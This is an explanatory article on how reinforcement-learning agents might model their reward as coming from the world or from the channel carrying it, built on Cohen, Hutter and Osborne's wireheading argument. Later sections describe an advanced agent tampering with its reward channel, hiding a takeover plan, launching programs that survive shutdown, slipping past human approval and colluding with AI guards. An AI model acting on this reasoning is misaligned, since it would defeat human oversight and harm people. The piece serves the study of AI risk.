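# Proximal and distal models of reward, and why observations cannot separate them

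## Reward, its source and the channel that carries it

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the program's designers try to keep high when things go as they want and low when they do not. The program can form a distal or a proximal model of where the reward comes from. In a distal model, the reward depends on the thing in the world that the designers care about. In a proximal model, it depends on the state of a nearby piece of equipment, such as a sensor, a wire or a cell of computer memory. Both models predict the same reward as long as the equipment works and nobody interferes with it, but programs that plan with different models may act very differently.

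In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (*AI Magazine*, 2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne analyse an idealised agent that learns about its goal from its observations. They find that the agent can never separate the message (the reward) from what the message is about, and that this gives it an incentive to take control of how its reward is delivered, an outcome that researchers often call wireheading.

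### Agents, actions and reward

The *agent* is the learning program. After each action it takes, it receives an observation, such as a camera image or a line of text, and a reward, which here is always a number between 0 and 1. The *history* is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing the next action from the history. The agent's algorithm looks for the policy that produces the highest total reward over time. The agent's *horizon* is how far ahead that total extends. A *myopic* agent has a very short horizon and counts only the next reward or the next few.

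In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter treat reward as part of what the agent perceives, alongside its ordinary observations. They note that, in a sense, the agent's goal is always to maximise reward. How to get reward differs between environments, and the agent has to find that out.

In 1933 the pathologist William Thompson asked how a doctor with two untested treatments should assign them to patients, one after another, to cure the most people. Cohen and Hutter describe the problem in an article on The Decoder, a technology news site. Choosing a treatment is the action, and a cured patient is the reward. The doctor does not know at the start how the chance of a cure depends on the treatment, and can only learn this by treating people.

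Chess and Go programs avoid most of this difficulty because they come with the rules of the game. They have an accurate model of what each move does and only have to work out how to play well. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen suggests that "optimal control" might be a better name for that kind of task. Nobody has a comparable model of the real world to give an agent, so an agent that acts there has to learn what its actions do, including what makes its reward go up.

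### World-models and how evidence moves them

What the agent learns about its environment takes the form of *world-models*. A world-model is a hypothesis that covers every history and every action the agent might take next, and gives a probability to each observation and reward that could follow. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, write a world-model ν as

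ν : H* × A ⇝ O × R

Here H* is the set of finite histories, A the set of actions, O the set of observations and R the set of rewards. The wavy arrow means that the output is random, so the model gives probabilities for the possible outputs rather than a single prediction.

The agent holds many world-models at once. Each has a weight w(ν) greater than zero before any data arrive, and the weights add up to 1. This starting weight is the model's *prior*. Once the agent has a history h, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a new weight, the *posterior*:

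w(ν | h) = w(ν) · P(h | ν) / Σ w(ν′) · P(h | ν′)

P(h | ν) is the probability that model ν assigned to what happened, and the denominator sums over all models ν′ so that the weights still add up to 1. A model gains weight when it assigned a higher probability to what happened than the other models did.

Suppose Thompson's doctor has two hypotheses about a new treatment. Under the first it cures 90% of patients, and under the second it cures 30%. The doctor starts with a weight of 0.2 on the first and 0.8 on the second. The first patient recovers. Multiplying each weight by the probability of a cure gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the first hypothesis and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for the second. Dividing each by their sum, 0.42, gives posteriors of about 0.43 and 0.57. A second patient recovers, and the same calculation raises the first hypothesis to about 0.69, so the doctor now considers it the more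 likely of the two.

The doctor's weights change because a cure has a probability of 90% under the hopeful hypothesis and 30% under the other. Each cure therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the hopeful hypothesis by 0.9/0.3 = 3. If a cure were equally probable under both hypotheses, the multiplier would be 1, and the weights would not change however many patients recovered.

The agent chooses the policy that would earn the most reward if its world-models were right. It can average over all of them by weight, or plan with only the most probable one, as the agent of Cohen and colleagues does. Either way, the agent will pursue whatever its models connect with reward, even if they are mistaken.

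The ideal agents in this literature consider an enormous number of hypotheses. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, has a model for every hypothesis that a computer could in principle calculate. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) observes that these must include the hypothesis that reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. No real machine could run such an agent, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter hope that the theory will inform agents that a machine could run. Much of the later disagreement is about how far conclusions about ideal agents apply to practical systems.

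Cohen and colleagues caution that a world-model need not contain anything a person would recognise as a description of the world. It is a black box that takes in histories and actions and outputs probabilities. Labels such as "reward comes from the key" and "reward comes from the operator's opinion" describe what each model predicts, and the agent may contain no such sentences.

### The box and the camera

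Cohen and his co-authors explain their argument with an imaginary device. Suppose the designers want an agent that makes the world better, and they own a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. The box is never wrong. The designers plan to let the agent see this number, learn how its actions change it, and choose the actions that raise it.

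The agent is a program on a computer, and the box is elsewhere in the room, so the designers point a camera at the display. Character-recognition software reads the digits in the camera's image, and the result travels down a wire to a memory cell in the agent's computer. The agent's algorithm takes the content of that cell as the reward. The camera, software, wire and cell make up the *reward channel*, the physical chain that carries the reward to the agent.

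On Hear This Idea, Cohen explains why designers don't simply write a goal such as "make the world better" into the program. Some part of the program would have to turn its actions, its observations and that text into a choice of action, and there is no clear way to write that part so that the program does what the text describes. Cohen has seen no convincing proposal, though he does not claim that the task is impossible.

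This answer still seems to apply to language models, even though people now routinely give them goals in plain words, because the models learned to follow instructions partly through reward. In the same interview, Cohen describes ChatGPT as a system that predicts plausible text while also trying to do well by a reward signal, with the developers' ratings of text as the source. An instruction affects such a model's behaviour partly because of earlier rewards, and those rewards also came through a channel. The problem therefore arises when developers train the model, rather than when someone uses it.

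The box is assumed to be perfect, although no such instrument exists, in order to separate the problem discussed here from the problem of flawed measures. Real measures of how the world is going are flawed, and an agent that maximises a flawed measure can do badly for that reason alone. Asked about showing the agent GDP figures instead, Cohen replies that this would probably be strictly worse than the box, since GDP is not exactly what people care about. The figures would also still have to reach the agent through a physical system, such as a camera or the internet.

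Poor measures have already produced well-known failures. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) includes the case of an agent in a boat-racing game that found a loop where its observed reward was high while its true reward was 0. Cohen and colleagues concede that readers might blame such cases on designers who specified the objective carelessly. The magic box rules out that explanation because it measures exactly the right thing, so any remaining trouble must arise between the display and the agent.

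*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes that stretch more generally and calls it the reward process. It typically has a mechanism that collects sensory data and an implemented reward function, usually a computer program running nearby, that turns the data into a number. In the box example, the camera collects the data and the character-recognition software turns it into a number. Everitt and his co-authors also distinguish the *intended* reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the *observed* reward, which the agent receives from the process. Standard theory assumes that designers can assign rewards so that maximising the rewards received amounts to completing the task. They question that assumption because an agent may be able to act on the process itself.

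Standard theory also makes the channel easy to forget, because it assumes that the agent cannot reach the mechanism that provides reward. The agent can then earn more only by changing the state of the world to which the mechanism responds. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) objects that, for a general-purpose agent, the computer that stores the rewards is part of the agent's environment. The camera and the wire are part of it too, and a sufficiently capable agent could learn about them as it learns about anything else.

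### Two explanations of the same number

The agent has a history of rewards and needs a world-model that predicts the next ones. Cohen describes two models that would both account for the rewards so far. In the *distal model*, μdist, the reward equals the number the box displays. Because the box is never wrong, this is the same as tying reward to how good the world is. In the *proximal model*, μprox, the reward equals the number the camera registers.

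"Distal" means far from the agent's own computation, and "proximal" means near it. Cohen takes the terms from the philosophical problem of distal content. The problem is to explain why a person's perception of a tree is about the tree rather than the light on the retina, when the light is a closer cause and accompanies the perception just as reliably.

The camera is only one link in the chain. A number passes through every link, and for each link there is a world-model in which reward equals that number. The proximal model is therefore a family of models that differ in what it would take to bring about the highest reward.

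| Model | Reward equals | Reward is 1 whenever |
|---|---|---|
| Distal | the number on the box | the world is as good as it could be |
| Proximal, at the camera | the number in the camera's image | an image of a "1" reaches the lens |
| Proximal, at the software | the digits that the software puts out | the software puts out a 1 |
| Proximal, at the wire | the number that the wire carries | the signal for 1 runs down the wire |
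| Proximal, at the memory cell | the number that the cell stores | the cell holds a 1 |

Only the model in the first row refers to the state of the world. Under the other four, a good state of the world is one way to get a reward of 1, but there are others, such as holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens. An agent could use the same sheet to find out which model is correct.

The argument still holds if we replace the magic box with a person who types in how satisfied they are. The distal model then ties reward to the person's satisfaction, while a proximal model ties it to the key they press or the value the computer stores. Cohen and colleagues had already considered a version of this in 2019, distinguishing the reward the operator gives from the reward held in the computer's memory. If a program rather than a person scores the agent's work, the program is one more link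 in the chain, with its own proximal model.

Distal and proximal models are easy to confuse with Everitt and colleagues' intended and observed rewards. Intended and observed reward are two quantities that an outsider who knew the whole set-up could compare. The distal and proximal models are hypotheses that the agent uses to predict a single quantity, the observed reward, which is the only one it receives. Even if every reward so far has matched the designers' intentions, the agent could have been using either kind of model.

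Cohen grants that an agent convinced of the distal model would try to make the world better, since by assumption the number on the box tracks how good the world is. It might still gather much power in the process. An agent convinced of a proximal model would instead look after a camera or a memory cell. Both agents would have learned from the same rewards, through the same channel, under the same well-intentioned designers, so none of these determines which model the agent will act on.

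## Why the record of past rewards fits both models

As long as the camera registers exactly what the box displays, the distal and proximal models give the same probability to every reward. Observing these rewards therefore cannot help the agent choose between the two models.

### The odds after a thousand rewards

A distal and a proximal model can be identical except for the source of the reward. Both then contain the same account of the world, of how the agent's actions change the number on the box, and of the camera pointed at the box. At any step, let b be the number on the box, c the number the camera registers, and r the reward. The distal model, μdist, adds the rule r = b, and the proximal model, μprox, adds r = c. The camera represents every link of the reward channel.

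To compare the two, divide the posterior of one by the posterior of the other. The denominator in Bayes' rule is the same for both and cancels, which leaves

w(μdist | h) / w(μprox | h) = [w(μdist) / w(μprox)] × [P(h | μdist) / P(h | μprox)]

The left side is the posterior odds. The right side is the prior odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the history h under one model divided by its probability under the other. A history is a sequence of steps, so its probability is a product of one factor per step, and the likelihood ratio is a product of one ratio per step.

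Suppose that c has equalled b at every step so far. If the models' shared account of the world gives a 60% chance that the box will show 0.7 after the agent's latest action, both models give a 60% chance to a reward of 0.7. When that reward arrives, the step contributes a factor of 0.6/0.6 = 1 to the likelihood ratio. Every other step also contributes a factor of 1, so the whole ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. An agent that starts with odds of 4 to 1 for the distal model would still have odds of 4 to 1 after 1,000 rewards or a million.

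The agent can learn a lot from its rewards without learning whether the distal or the proximal model is right. For example, suppose it starts with a weight of 0.4 on the distal model, 0.1 on the proximal model, and 0.5 on a third model, in which reward depends on the time of day. If the time-of-day model assigns half as much probability to each reward as the other two do, ten rewards reduce its weight relative to theirs by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The three weights are then about 0.799, 0.200 and 0.001. The distal and proximal models have both almost doubled their weight, but the odds between them are still 4 to 1. The agent now predicts its rewards well only because it has nearly ruled out the time-of-day model, and this has no bearing on the choice between box and camera.

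Two models are *observationally equivalent* when they give the same probability to everything observed so far. On Hear This Idea, when a host asks where the reward is actually coming from, Cohen answers that both models should count as equally correct if the agent never interrupts the channel. They are equally correct about the rewards the agent receives, but less clearly so as whole models, because a world-model also covers actions the agent never takes. The distal model is wrong about what would happen if someone covered the lens, even if nobody ever does, but the record contains no case that would show the error.

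Whether such a case can arise depends on what the agent can do. A chess program can only move pieces, and Cohen finds it hard to see how it could make the result on the board differ from the result the computer records. It might have to use its pawn moves to send a message to the people watching. For such a program, the two models may stay equivalent for as long as it runs. An agent that can move objects around a room could create such a case with just a sheet of paper.

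### A sheet of paper in front of the lens

A *discriminating experiment* is an action after which the two models predict different rewards. Cohen's example is to put a piece of paper with a number on it between the box and the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.3. The agent has just received a reward of 0.3 and has no reason to think the world has changed since. It slides in a sheet with a 1 on it. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.3, and the proximal model predicts 1.

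Equipment sometimes fails, so let each model allow for error by giving a probability of 0.99 to its own prediction and 0.01 to the other number. The camera registers the 1, the software reads it, and the memory cell stores it. The agent receives a reward of 1. The likelihood ratio is 0.01/0.99 = 1/99, and the odds for the distal model change from 4 to 1 to

4 × 1/99 ≈ 0.04

or about 1 to 25. If these are the only two models, the weight of the distal model has dropped from 80% to about 4%. A second trial with the same result takes the odds to about 1 to 2,450.

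A strong prior delays this outcome but does not prevent it. If the errors are independent, an agent that starts with odds of a million to one for the distal model will be at roughly even odds after three trials and about 1 to 96 after a fourth. An agent with such a prior might never run the trials, but that depends on what it would have to give up to test and what it expects to gain.

Before the trial, the agent does not know how it will turn out. With odds of 4 to 1 for the distal model, the agent assigns a probability of 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.794 to a reward of 0.3. If that reward came, the odds for the distal model would rise to 396 to 1. The designers built the channel, so they know that the number on the box can reach the memory cell only through the camera, and that a reward of 0.3 could only come from a malfunction.

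The agent does not have to place the sheet itself. It gets the same evidence when an engineer checks the camera with a test card, or when an accident makes the camera's number differ from the box's, as long as the agent can tell that they differ. When Cohen introduces the equivalence, he says that both models fit the past equally well if nothing surprising has happened to the channel.

### Before and after interference

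As long as nobody has interfered with the channel, no reward can refute either model. Once somebody has, the rewards can count against the distal model, but they can never rule out every proximal model and leave the distal one. In their abstract, Cohen and colleagues write that the agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied its designers, and that "no observation can refute that". Cohen's account of the paper test makes clear that the tie between the models can end, although the quoted phrase alone could suggest that it is permanent.

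The reason lies in how causal chains work. If A causes B and B causes C, then someone who already knows B usually learns nothing more about C by finding out about A. Philosophers say that B *screens off* A from C. The idea is part of the way Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, describe the chain from an object in the world to a belief about it. Applied to the reward channel, it gives

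P(r | c, b) = P(r | c)

Once the agent knows what number the camera registered, learning the number on the box does not change its prediction of the reward. But if it knows only the number on the box, learning what the camera registered can still improve its prediction, since a sheet of paper might be in the way. In an undisturbed record, the two numbers always match, so the agent never observes a case where this difference matters.

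The camera screens off the box, but it isn't special in this respect. The software's output screens off the camera, and the memory cell screens off everything before it. The location of the interference determines which models fail.

| Interference | Models that predict the wrong reward | Models that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| A sheet of paper covers the lens | box | camera, software, wire, cell |
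| Someone alters the software's output | box, camera | software, wire, cell |
| Someone replaces the signal on the wire | box, camera, software | wire, cell |
| Someone overwrites the memory cell | box, camera, software, wire | cell |

An agent that altered the software's output would therefore find that the camera model was wrong too. Rewards could refute every model except the one at the end of the chain, in which reward equals whatever the memory cell holds. That model is close to true by definition, because the agent's algorithm reads its reward from the cell.

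The distal model can fit the paper test if it includes an exception: reward equals the number on the box unless a sheet covers the lens, in which case it equals the number on the sheet. This amended model fits every reward so far, but it is little use to the designers because an agent that plans with it also expects a reward of 1 from holding up a sheet of paper with a 1 on it. Each new kind of interference would require another exception, and each exception would bring the model's predictions closer to those of a proximal model.

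### Can designers supply the missing data?

If both models fit an undisturbed record equally well, the designers might disturb it on purpose during training. A host of the podcast suggests putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times and telling the agent that these cases do not count. Cohen replies that the hard part is how to tell the agent. He imagines the designers pressing a button to signal that the current reward is not the real one, and a wire carrying that signal to the agent's computer.

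Suppose first that the computer withholds the reward whenever someone presses the button. The agent then receives no reward in a covered trial, so the models have no reward to predict. The agent learns that pressing the button makes the reward disappear, and both models can include that fact. The likelihood ratio for each covered trial is 1, so a hundred of them leave odds of 4 to 1 unchanged. Cohen points out that the proximal model now ties reward to the camera's number as long as nobody presses the button, and that it can assign any number to the times when somebody does, because the agent never sees a reward then.

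The designers might manage to convey something stronger, namely that the true reward in a covered trial is anything but the number on the sheet. The proximal model then needs a definite clause about the button, but a short one will do:

r = c if nobody is pressing the button, and r = 0 if somebody is

This fits the training data as long as no sheet shows a 0. Cohen's other example puts 1 in place of 0, which fits as long as no sheet shows a 1. Designers could rule out both clauses by using sheets with both numbers, but slightly longer clauses would still fit. Either clause also gives the agent a reason to control the button, along with the rest of the equipment. If the agent expects a reward of 1 from the button, it would benefit from pressing it, and if it expects 0, it would benefit from keeping people away from it.

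The clause makes the proximal model more complex while, in Cohen's view, leaving the distal model as it was, so a learner that favours simple hypotheses would move some weight to the distal model. If each extra bit of description halved a model's prior weight, a clause of three bits would raise the odds for the distal model from 4 to 1 to 32 to 1. This adjustment to the prior happens only once, and pressing the button more often would not add to it. One paper test with the button left alone would then bring the odds down to about 1 to 3.

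The designers may gain even less than this. A distal model also needs a clause about the button, because it has to predict when rewards will disappear. The proximal model needs more complexity than the distal one only if the signal reveals that the covered number was wrong, and merely withholding the reward does not reveal that. Cohen suggests that designers might use methods like the button to make the proximal model so much more complex than the distal one that the agent never considers it, and he would like people to investigate whether such approaches are reasonable. Any success would come from the agent's prior, because the covered trials do not distinguish the models.

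A more direct method is to give the agent the correct reward while the camera is covered. The sheet shows 1, the box shows 0.3, and a designer types 0.3 into the computer. The camera model predicted a reward of 1, so this time the camera model does badly. With the same error rate as before, the odds for the distal model against the camera model rise from 4:1 to 396:1. Training data can therefore favour the distal model over a particular proximal rival.

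But the typed number also reached the agent through a memory cell. The model that equates reward with the cell's content gave 0.3 the same probability as the distal model did, so the odds between those two have not changed. A second camera, a panel of people or a separate checking program would not separate the two models either, since each would only add a link to the channel.

### What the agent takes the reward to be

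The paper test assumes the standard set-up, in which the number the agent receives is both what its world-models predict and what its algorithm adds up and maximises. A reward of 1 that comes from a sheet of paper is therefore worth exactly as much as a reward of 1 that comes from the box. In the interview, Cohen describes reward both as an observation that the algorithm treats as evidence about its goal and as "that which is to be maximized". The choice between these descriptions matters a great deal, but only when the lens is covered.

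A doctor uses a thermometer to find out how a patient is doing. If it shows 41 °C and she knows that someone held it against a lamp, she concludes that the reading is wrong. She can discount it because she cares about the patient's health, and the reading is only evidence of that health, not what it consists in.

An agent could treat the number in its memory cell in the same way. It might then have one hypothesis that its *goal* is a high number on the box and another that its goal is a high number in the camera's image. Both hypotheses include the same account of how the camera works, so under either one the agent expects a reading of 1 when a sheet with a 1 covers the lens. With the same error rate as before, the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.99 = 1, so the paper test leaves the odds at 4 to 1 for the box and refutes neither hypothesis.

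Such an agent would not automatically pursue what the designers want, because it still has no evidence that separates the two goals. Its prior determines which one it pursues, both before and after interference. If the prior favours the camera, no reading will correct it. But a good prior would last, whereas in an agent that maximises the received number, a few sheets of paper can overturn even a very strong one.

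This also affects how to read Cohen and colleagues' claim that the agent can never separate the message from what the message is about. The claim holds in both directions for an agent that treats reward as evidence, and the two hypotheses stay tied whatever the agent does to the camera. But if the agent maximises the number it receives, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, the experiment goes against the distal model. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* studies another kind of agent, which does not perceive its reward directly and has to estimate it through experiments that may be costly.

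### The problem of distal content

Fred Dretske, who worked on the philosophical problem from which Cohen took his terms, used *indication* to explain how an inner state can be about a distant object. A state indicates a condition if it reliably occurs together with that condition. When evolution or learning gives the state control over behaviour because it indicates the condition, the state acquires the function of indicating it, and that function settles what the state represents. Dretske saw a difficulty in this theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains with his example of ocean bacteria. The bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down to sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards to their death. It is unclear whether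 the inner magnet has then misrepresented where the sediment is, because it has correctly indicated the local magnetic north, and evolution selected it for indicating both, since it indicated the sediment only by indicating north.

This is the indeterminacy objection, and tightening or loosening the notion of indication does not remove it. Buckner (2022) argues in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that if indication requires a perfect correlation during learning, the theory does not allow for the mistakes that animals make while they learn. If a weaker correlation is enough, too many conditions qualify, since the same state in a bird's brain may correlate with flies, with prey and with small dark moving specks. Roche and Sober examined eight theories that determine what a state represents from causes and probabilities alone, together with 240 combinations of them. Some of the theories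 can make a state represent the distant object rather than the nearer signal, and some allow for error by excluding contents such as "a dog or a distant fox", but none can do both.

Dretske later answered that the creature needs more than one way to detect the object. Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* illustrates this with a kangaroo rat that can detect a rattlesnake by sight or sound. The rat's inner state cannot be about the sight alone, because the sound also produces it. A critic can reply that the state represents "this sight or that sound", just as one can add a clause about the button to the proximal model. Dretske therefore required that the animal be able to learn new signs of the snake without limit, such as its smell, so that the state could not represent a fixed list of signals. Garson defends this solution, though other philosophers dispute it.

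This argument does not seem to carry over to reward. An agent could learn to read the box through any number of cameras and microphones, but every reward would still be stored in the same memory cell, so the model "reward equals what the cell holds" needs no list of signals. In the philosophical debate, Roche and Sober can exclude the corresponding proposal from the start, because a belief does not cause itself and so cannot be about its own occurrence. Nothing excludes the cell model as a hypothesis about reward, and it predicts reward better than any of its rivals.

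On Buckner's theory, a state represents whatever it would come to indicate better over time as the creature corrects its prediction errors. A creature that mistakes a decoy for a duck is surprised when the decoy does not quack, and revises its idea of ducks. If the same rule applied to an agent that predicts its own reward, it would favour the proximal model. The agent that expected 0.3 and received 1 has made a prediction error, and it corrects the error by attending less to the box and more to the camera.

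## The case that an advanced agent will take control of its reward

An agent that has run the paper test knows that its reward follows the camera and not the box. Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would run such a test, then take control of the reward channel and permanently keep people away from it. In their article on The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of such an agent.

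Parts of this argument are older. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that an agent may have an incentive to coerce or harm a person who helps decide its reward, and that an agent that has found an easy way to get high reward won't be inclined to stop. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter compared two world-models, one in which reward equals the number someone enters at a certain keyboard in Oxford and one in which it equals the operators' satisfaction. They noted that an ordinary Bayesian agent would gain from experimenting with the keyboard, because it would then know which model to plan with.

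The 2022 paper builds its argument on six assumptions.

| Assumption | Step that depends on it |
|---|---|
| 1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as people do. | The agent thinks of the proximal model as well as the distal one. |
| 2. An advanced agent is likely to weigh the costs and benefits of learning something, and to act rationally on the result. | The agent tries to find out which model is right if the answer is worth having. |
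| 3. An advanced agent is unlikely to have a large prior bias against the proximal model. | The agent takes the proximal model seriously before it has any evidence for it. |
| 4. An experiment that separates the two models costs little according to both of them. | The agent runs the experiment, which refutes the distal model. |
| 5. If no theoretical argument could conceivably rule out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it. | Some course of action would give the agent lasting control of the channel. |
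| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a weaker one in a game if winning is possible. | People who try to stop the agent fail. |

An agent that meets assumptions 1 to 4 would take control of its reward if it could, and assumptions 5 and 6 imply that it could. Cohen accepts exceptions to the three assumptions about the experiment (2, 3 and 4): a deliberately pessimistic agent may never find the experiment worth trying, a chess program may dismiss the proximal model from the start, and a myopic agent may find that any experiment gives up too much immediate reward.

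### Forming hypotheses about reward

Cohen and colleagues support assumption 1 with the example of an agent that talks with a depressed patient. A human therapist forms hypotheses about what is causing the depression and what might relieve it. It is hard to imagine an agent outperforming the therapist unless it can form such hypotheses at least as well.

The step from depression to reward relies on people already being able to see that reward might come from the camera. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen calls this the key insight. If people can think of some ways an agent's reward might depend on its actions, a very advanced agent should think of them too. Everitt and colleagues reasoned the same way in 2019. They found no principled reason why a future learning system couldn't see how tampering would raise the observed reward, since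 people can see it.

The therapist is a weaker example than she seems, because her hypotheses are about the patient. She may treat patients effectively without asking what determines her salary, and an agent might likewise understand depression without any view on where its reward comes from. When a reader raised a similar point, Cohen regretted that the wording of the assumption didn't make his meaning clear. He means that the agent *will* form these hypotheses, not only that it can, and that they cover how the environment produces reward.

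Cohen gives a better example on Hear This Idea. An agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend its first few attempts at each game guessing what earns reward and testing those guesses, then use the remaining attempts to collect as much reward as possible. Experience with earlier games helps, but it won't always reveal what a new game rewards. Cohen thinks some difficult and economically valuable tasks are like this, since the agent has to learn what counts as success while doing them. He accepts that an agent could do certain narrow tasks well without this kind of reasoning.

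One reader objected that Cohen was adding an assumption when he said that every successful agent must consider where reward comes from and then act to maximise it. Cohen replied that he was only defining his terms, and asked why an agent that plays sufficiently varied games competently should not be described as "aiming to maximize predicted future rewards". The reader answered that, if Cohen is right, a very capable reward maximiser would interfere with the score and stop playing properly, so an agent that simply cared about the games would play better. This answer has some force, because Cohen's description fits an agent as long as a high score and good play go together, but his argument depends on what the agent does once it can have one without the other. Researchers who deny that trained agents aim at reward reject this step of the argument.

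### Why altering a memory cell is not enough

The University of Oxford's article gives the example of an agent that gets reward when its camera detects a human smile. The agent might glue a photograph of a smiling person onto the camera. The article compares the result to heroin addiction, and Everitt and colleagues mention a 1954 experiment in which researchers put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains. But unlike an addict, the agent would keep its full ability to plan and would use it to make sure nobody removed the photograph. It might eliminate anyone who could.

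A host of the podcast Hear This Idea asks why an agent clever enough to defend itself against the whole world wouldn't just change a line of its own code, which sounds much easier. Cohen's answer depends on which proximal model the agent has adopted. If it believes reward equals the number the camera registers, changing its code gets it no reward. If it believes reward equals the content of the memory cell, writing a 1 into the cell works, but only while the 1 stays there, and people would notice and switch the computer off.

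Suppose honest work would earn the agent an average reward of 0.7 a day for ten years, a total of about 2,555. Overwriting the cell earns 1 a day, but if someone shuts the computer down after the first day, the total is 1. To do better than honest work, the agent also has to keep people from resetting the cell or turning off the machine. It would have to protect its tampering in the same way at any other point in the channel, so Cohen's conclusion depends little on which proximal model the agent settles on.

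In a later essay, Cohen argues that it would not help to build an agent that plans as if nobody could ever press its off switch, even though such an agent would have no reason to guard the switch. Any plan to seize control has to stay hidden until people can no longer stop it, and a good plan would not depend on the original agent continuing to run. The agent might start a second program to gather power and protect the reward channel, and that program would keep doing so even if people switched off the first agent.

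How much power would be enough? Cohen's answer is that the agent always has a use for more. He imagines that it can raise its probability of receiving maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. If failure means no reward at all, the gain is

(10⁻⁶ − 10⁻⁷) × 1,000,000 years = 0.9 years

of maximal reward. An improvement of less than one in a million is worth almost a year of perfect reward to this agent. People would ask whether such a small gain in safety justified the energy, but energy has no cost for an agent that counts only reward, except that it can't use the same energy twice. Cohen therefore expects it to build defences against comets. In the Decoder article, the dangers to the camera include asteroids, cosmic rays and "meddling humans". Cohen and Hutter conclude that people would have to compete with the agent for "every joule of usable energy on Earth",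 and that an agent able to win this competition would leave them none to live on.

Cohen himself notes that when the agent is almost certain of maximal reward, untried actions, such as breaking apart its own computer, become less attractive because something might go wrong. This could limit the agent's expansion, since the same caution would seem to apply to a comet defence or a war. An agent that plans well would stop expanding once the next project endangered the channel more than it protected it. It might reach that point only after taking the energy that people need, but whether it would depends on the particular risks and can't be inferred from a desire for ever more security alone.

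Another host asks whether the proximal model matters, since any agent might seize power to keep people from interfering with its plans. Cohen answers that it can matter, for example when the reward comes from a person who types in how satisfied they are. An agent with the distal model has to consider that the person may not like being conquered, while an agent with the proximal model needs to account for the person's feelings only while that person controls the keyboard.

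### Whether lasting control is possible

Assumption 5 is about the agent's *action space*, the set of things it can do. An agent that can only move chess pieces may be unable to take over anything, but one that can send text to people has far more options, because people can carry out what it suggests. Cohen's essay describes a role-playing experiment from 2002 in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a confined AI. Three people played its operators, all sure that nothing he said could sway them, and two agreed to give him wider access. This is some evidence that people can misjudge their own resistance to persuasion, but three role-plays are weak evidence about whether text could be enough to take control of the world.

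The reasoning behind assumption 5 is somewhat persuasive when the action space is large, because anyone who claims that no plan would work has to rule out every plan, including those that no person has thought of. Still, the reasoning infers that success is probably possible from the fact that nobody could show it is impossible, and many projects that no theory forbids fail for lack of time or materials. The agent needs a plan that works with its particular actions before people notice.

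Cohen has designed a set-up in which he thinks assumption 5 would fail. The agent and a human operator share a sealed room. The agent can only display text to the operator, and it counts only the reward it receives before the operator leaves. If any information seems about to leak out, a monitoring system ends the session early. The agent might still manipulate the operator into giving it undeserved rewards, but Cohen thinks that engineers could show that it has no way to affect the outside world in time. However, the agent can be useful only through what the operator understands. This is inconvenient, so Cohen doesn't expect many developers to use such a room unless they are worried about this particular argument or the law requires it.

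### Whether the agent would win

The "game" in assumption 6 is a contest over resources. The agent would use energy to secure its reward channel, and people would use it for purposes such as growing food. Cohen thinks it is fairly clear that a sufficiently advanced agent would win.

The assumption is safe partly because of how he defines his terms. In the essay, a dangerously advanced AI is one that could take over the world if it wanted to, and he says assumption 6 then amounts to the claim that this concept is coherent. He does not expect an AI of human ability to be an existential threat, except by helping to create more advanced ones. On Hear This Idea, he says agents of the relevant kind might take another 80 years to arrive, though he thinks a delay that long is unlikely.

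He also doubts that a milder version of the argument applies to weaker agents. An agent that can't take over the world gets switched off if it does anything that looks bad, so interfering with its reward would be a poor way to get more of it. If he is right, a long record of good behaviour in weaker agents would be little evidence that their successors will be safe, because we would expect the same record whether or not those successors are dangerous.

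One of the hosts remarks that large and capable groups of people have tried to conquer the world and failed, and Cohen agrees that it is very hard. People would also start with great advantages, including possession of the power stations, the weapons and the computer that runs the agent. Even a strong chess player can lose after giving up enough pieces at the start. Assumption 6 applies only "if winning is possible", so the argument still needs assumption 5 to establish that the agent can win from its actual starting position.

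Cohen thinks that having a person approve each action adds very little protection. An agent that plans to seize power has to avoid suspicious actions anyway, so a person who blocks only suspicious actions would rarely block it.

### Agents that watch one another

People might use other AI agents as guards. Cohen replies that guards not much more capable than people would make no real difference. If the guards are much more capable, and also plan over the long term to maximise reward, then assumptions 1 to 4 apply to them, and they would take control of their own reward if they could.

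In that case the most advanced agent can offer the guards a program that takes over the world and secures maximal reward for all of them, provided that they raise no alarm. Cohen sees no reason for the guards to refuse, since they would get everything they are trying to get without having to negotiate or help. He makes the same objection to longer chains of supervision, in which people oversee an agent that oversees a more capable one.

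If two agents have similar ability and neither can defeat the other, he expects them to cooperate at people's expense. A defence against comets would protect both agents' reward channels, so they would lose little by sharing resources, while a fight would put both channels at risk.

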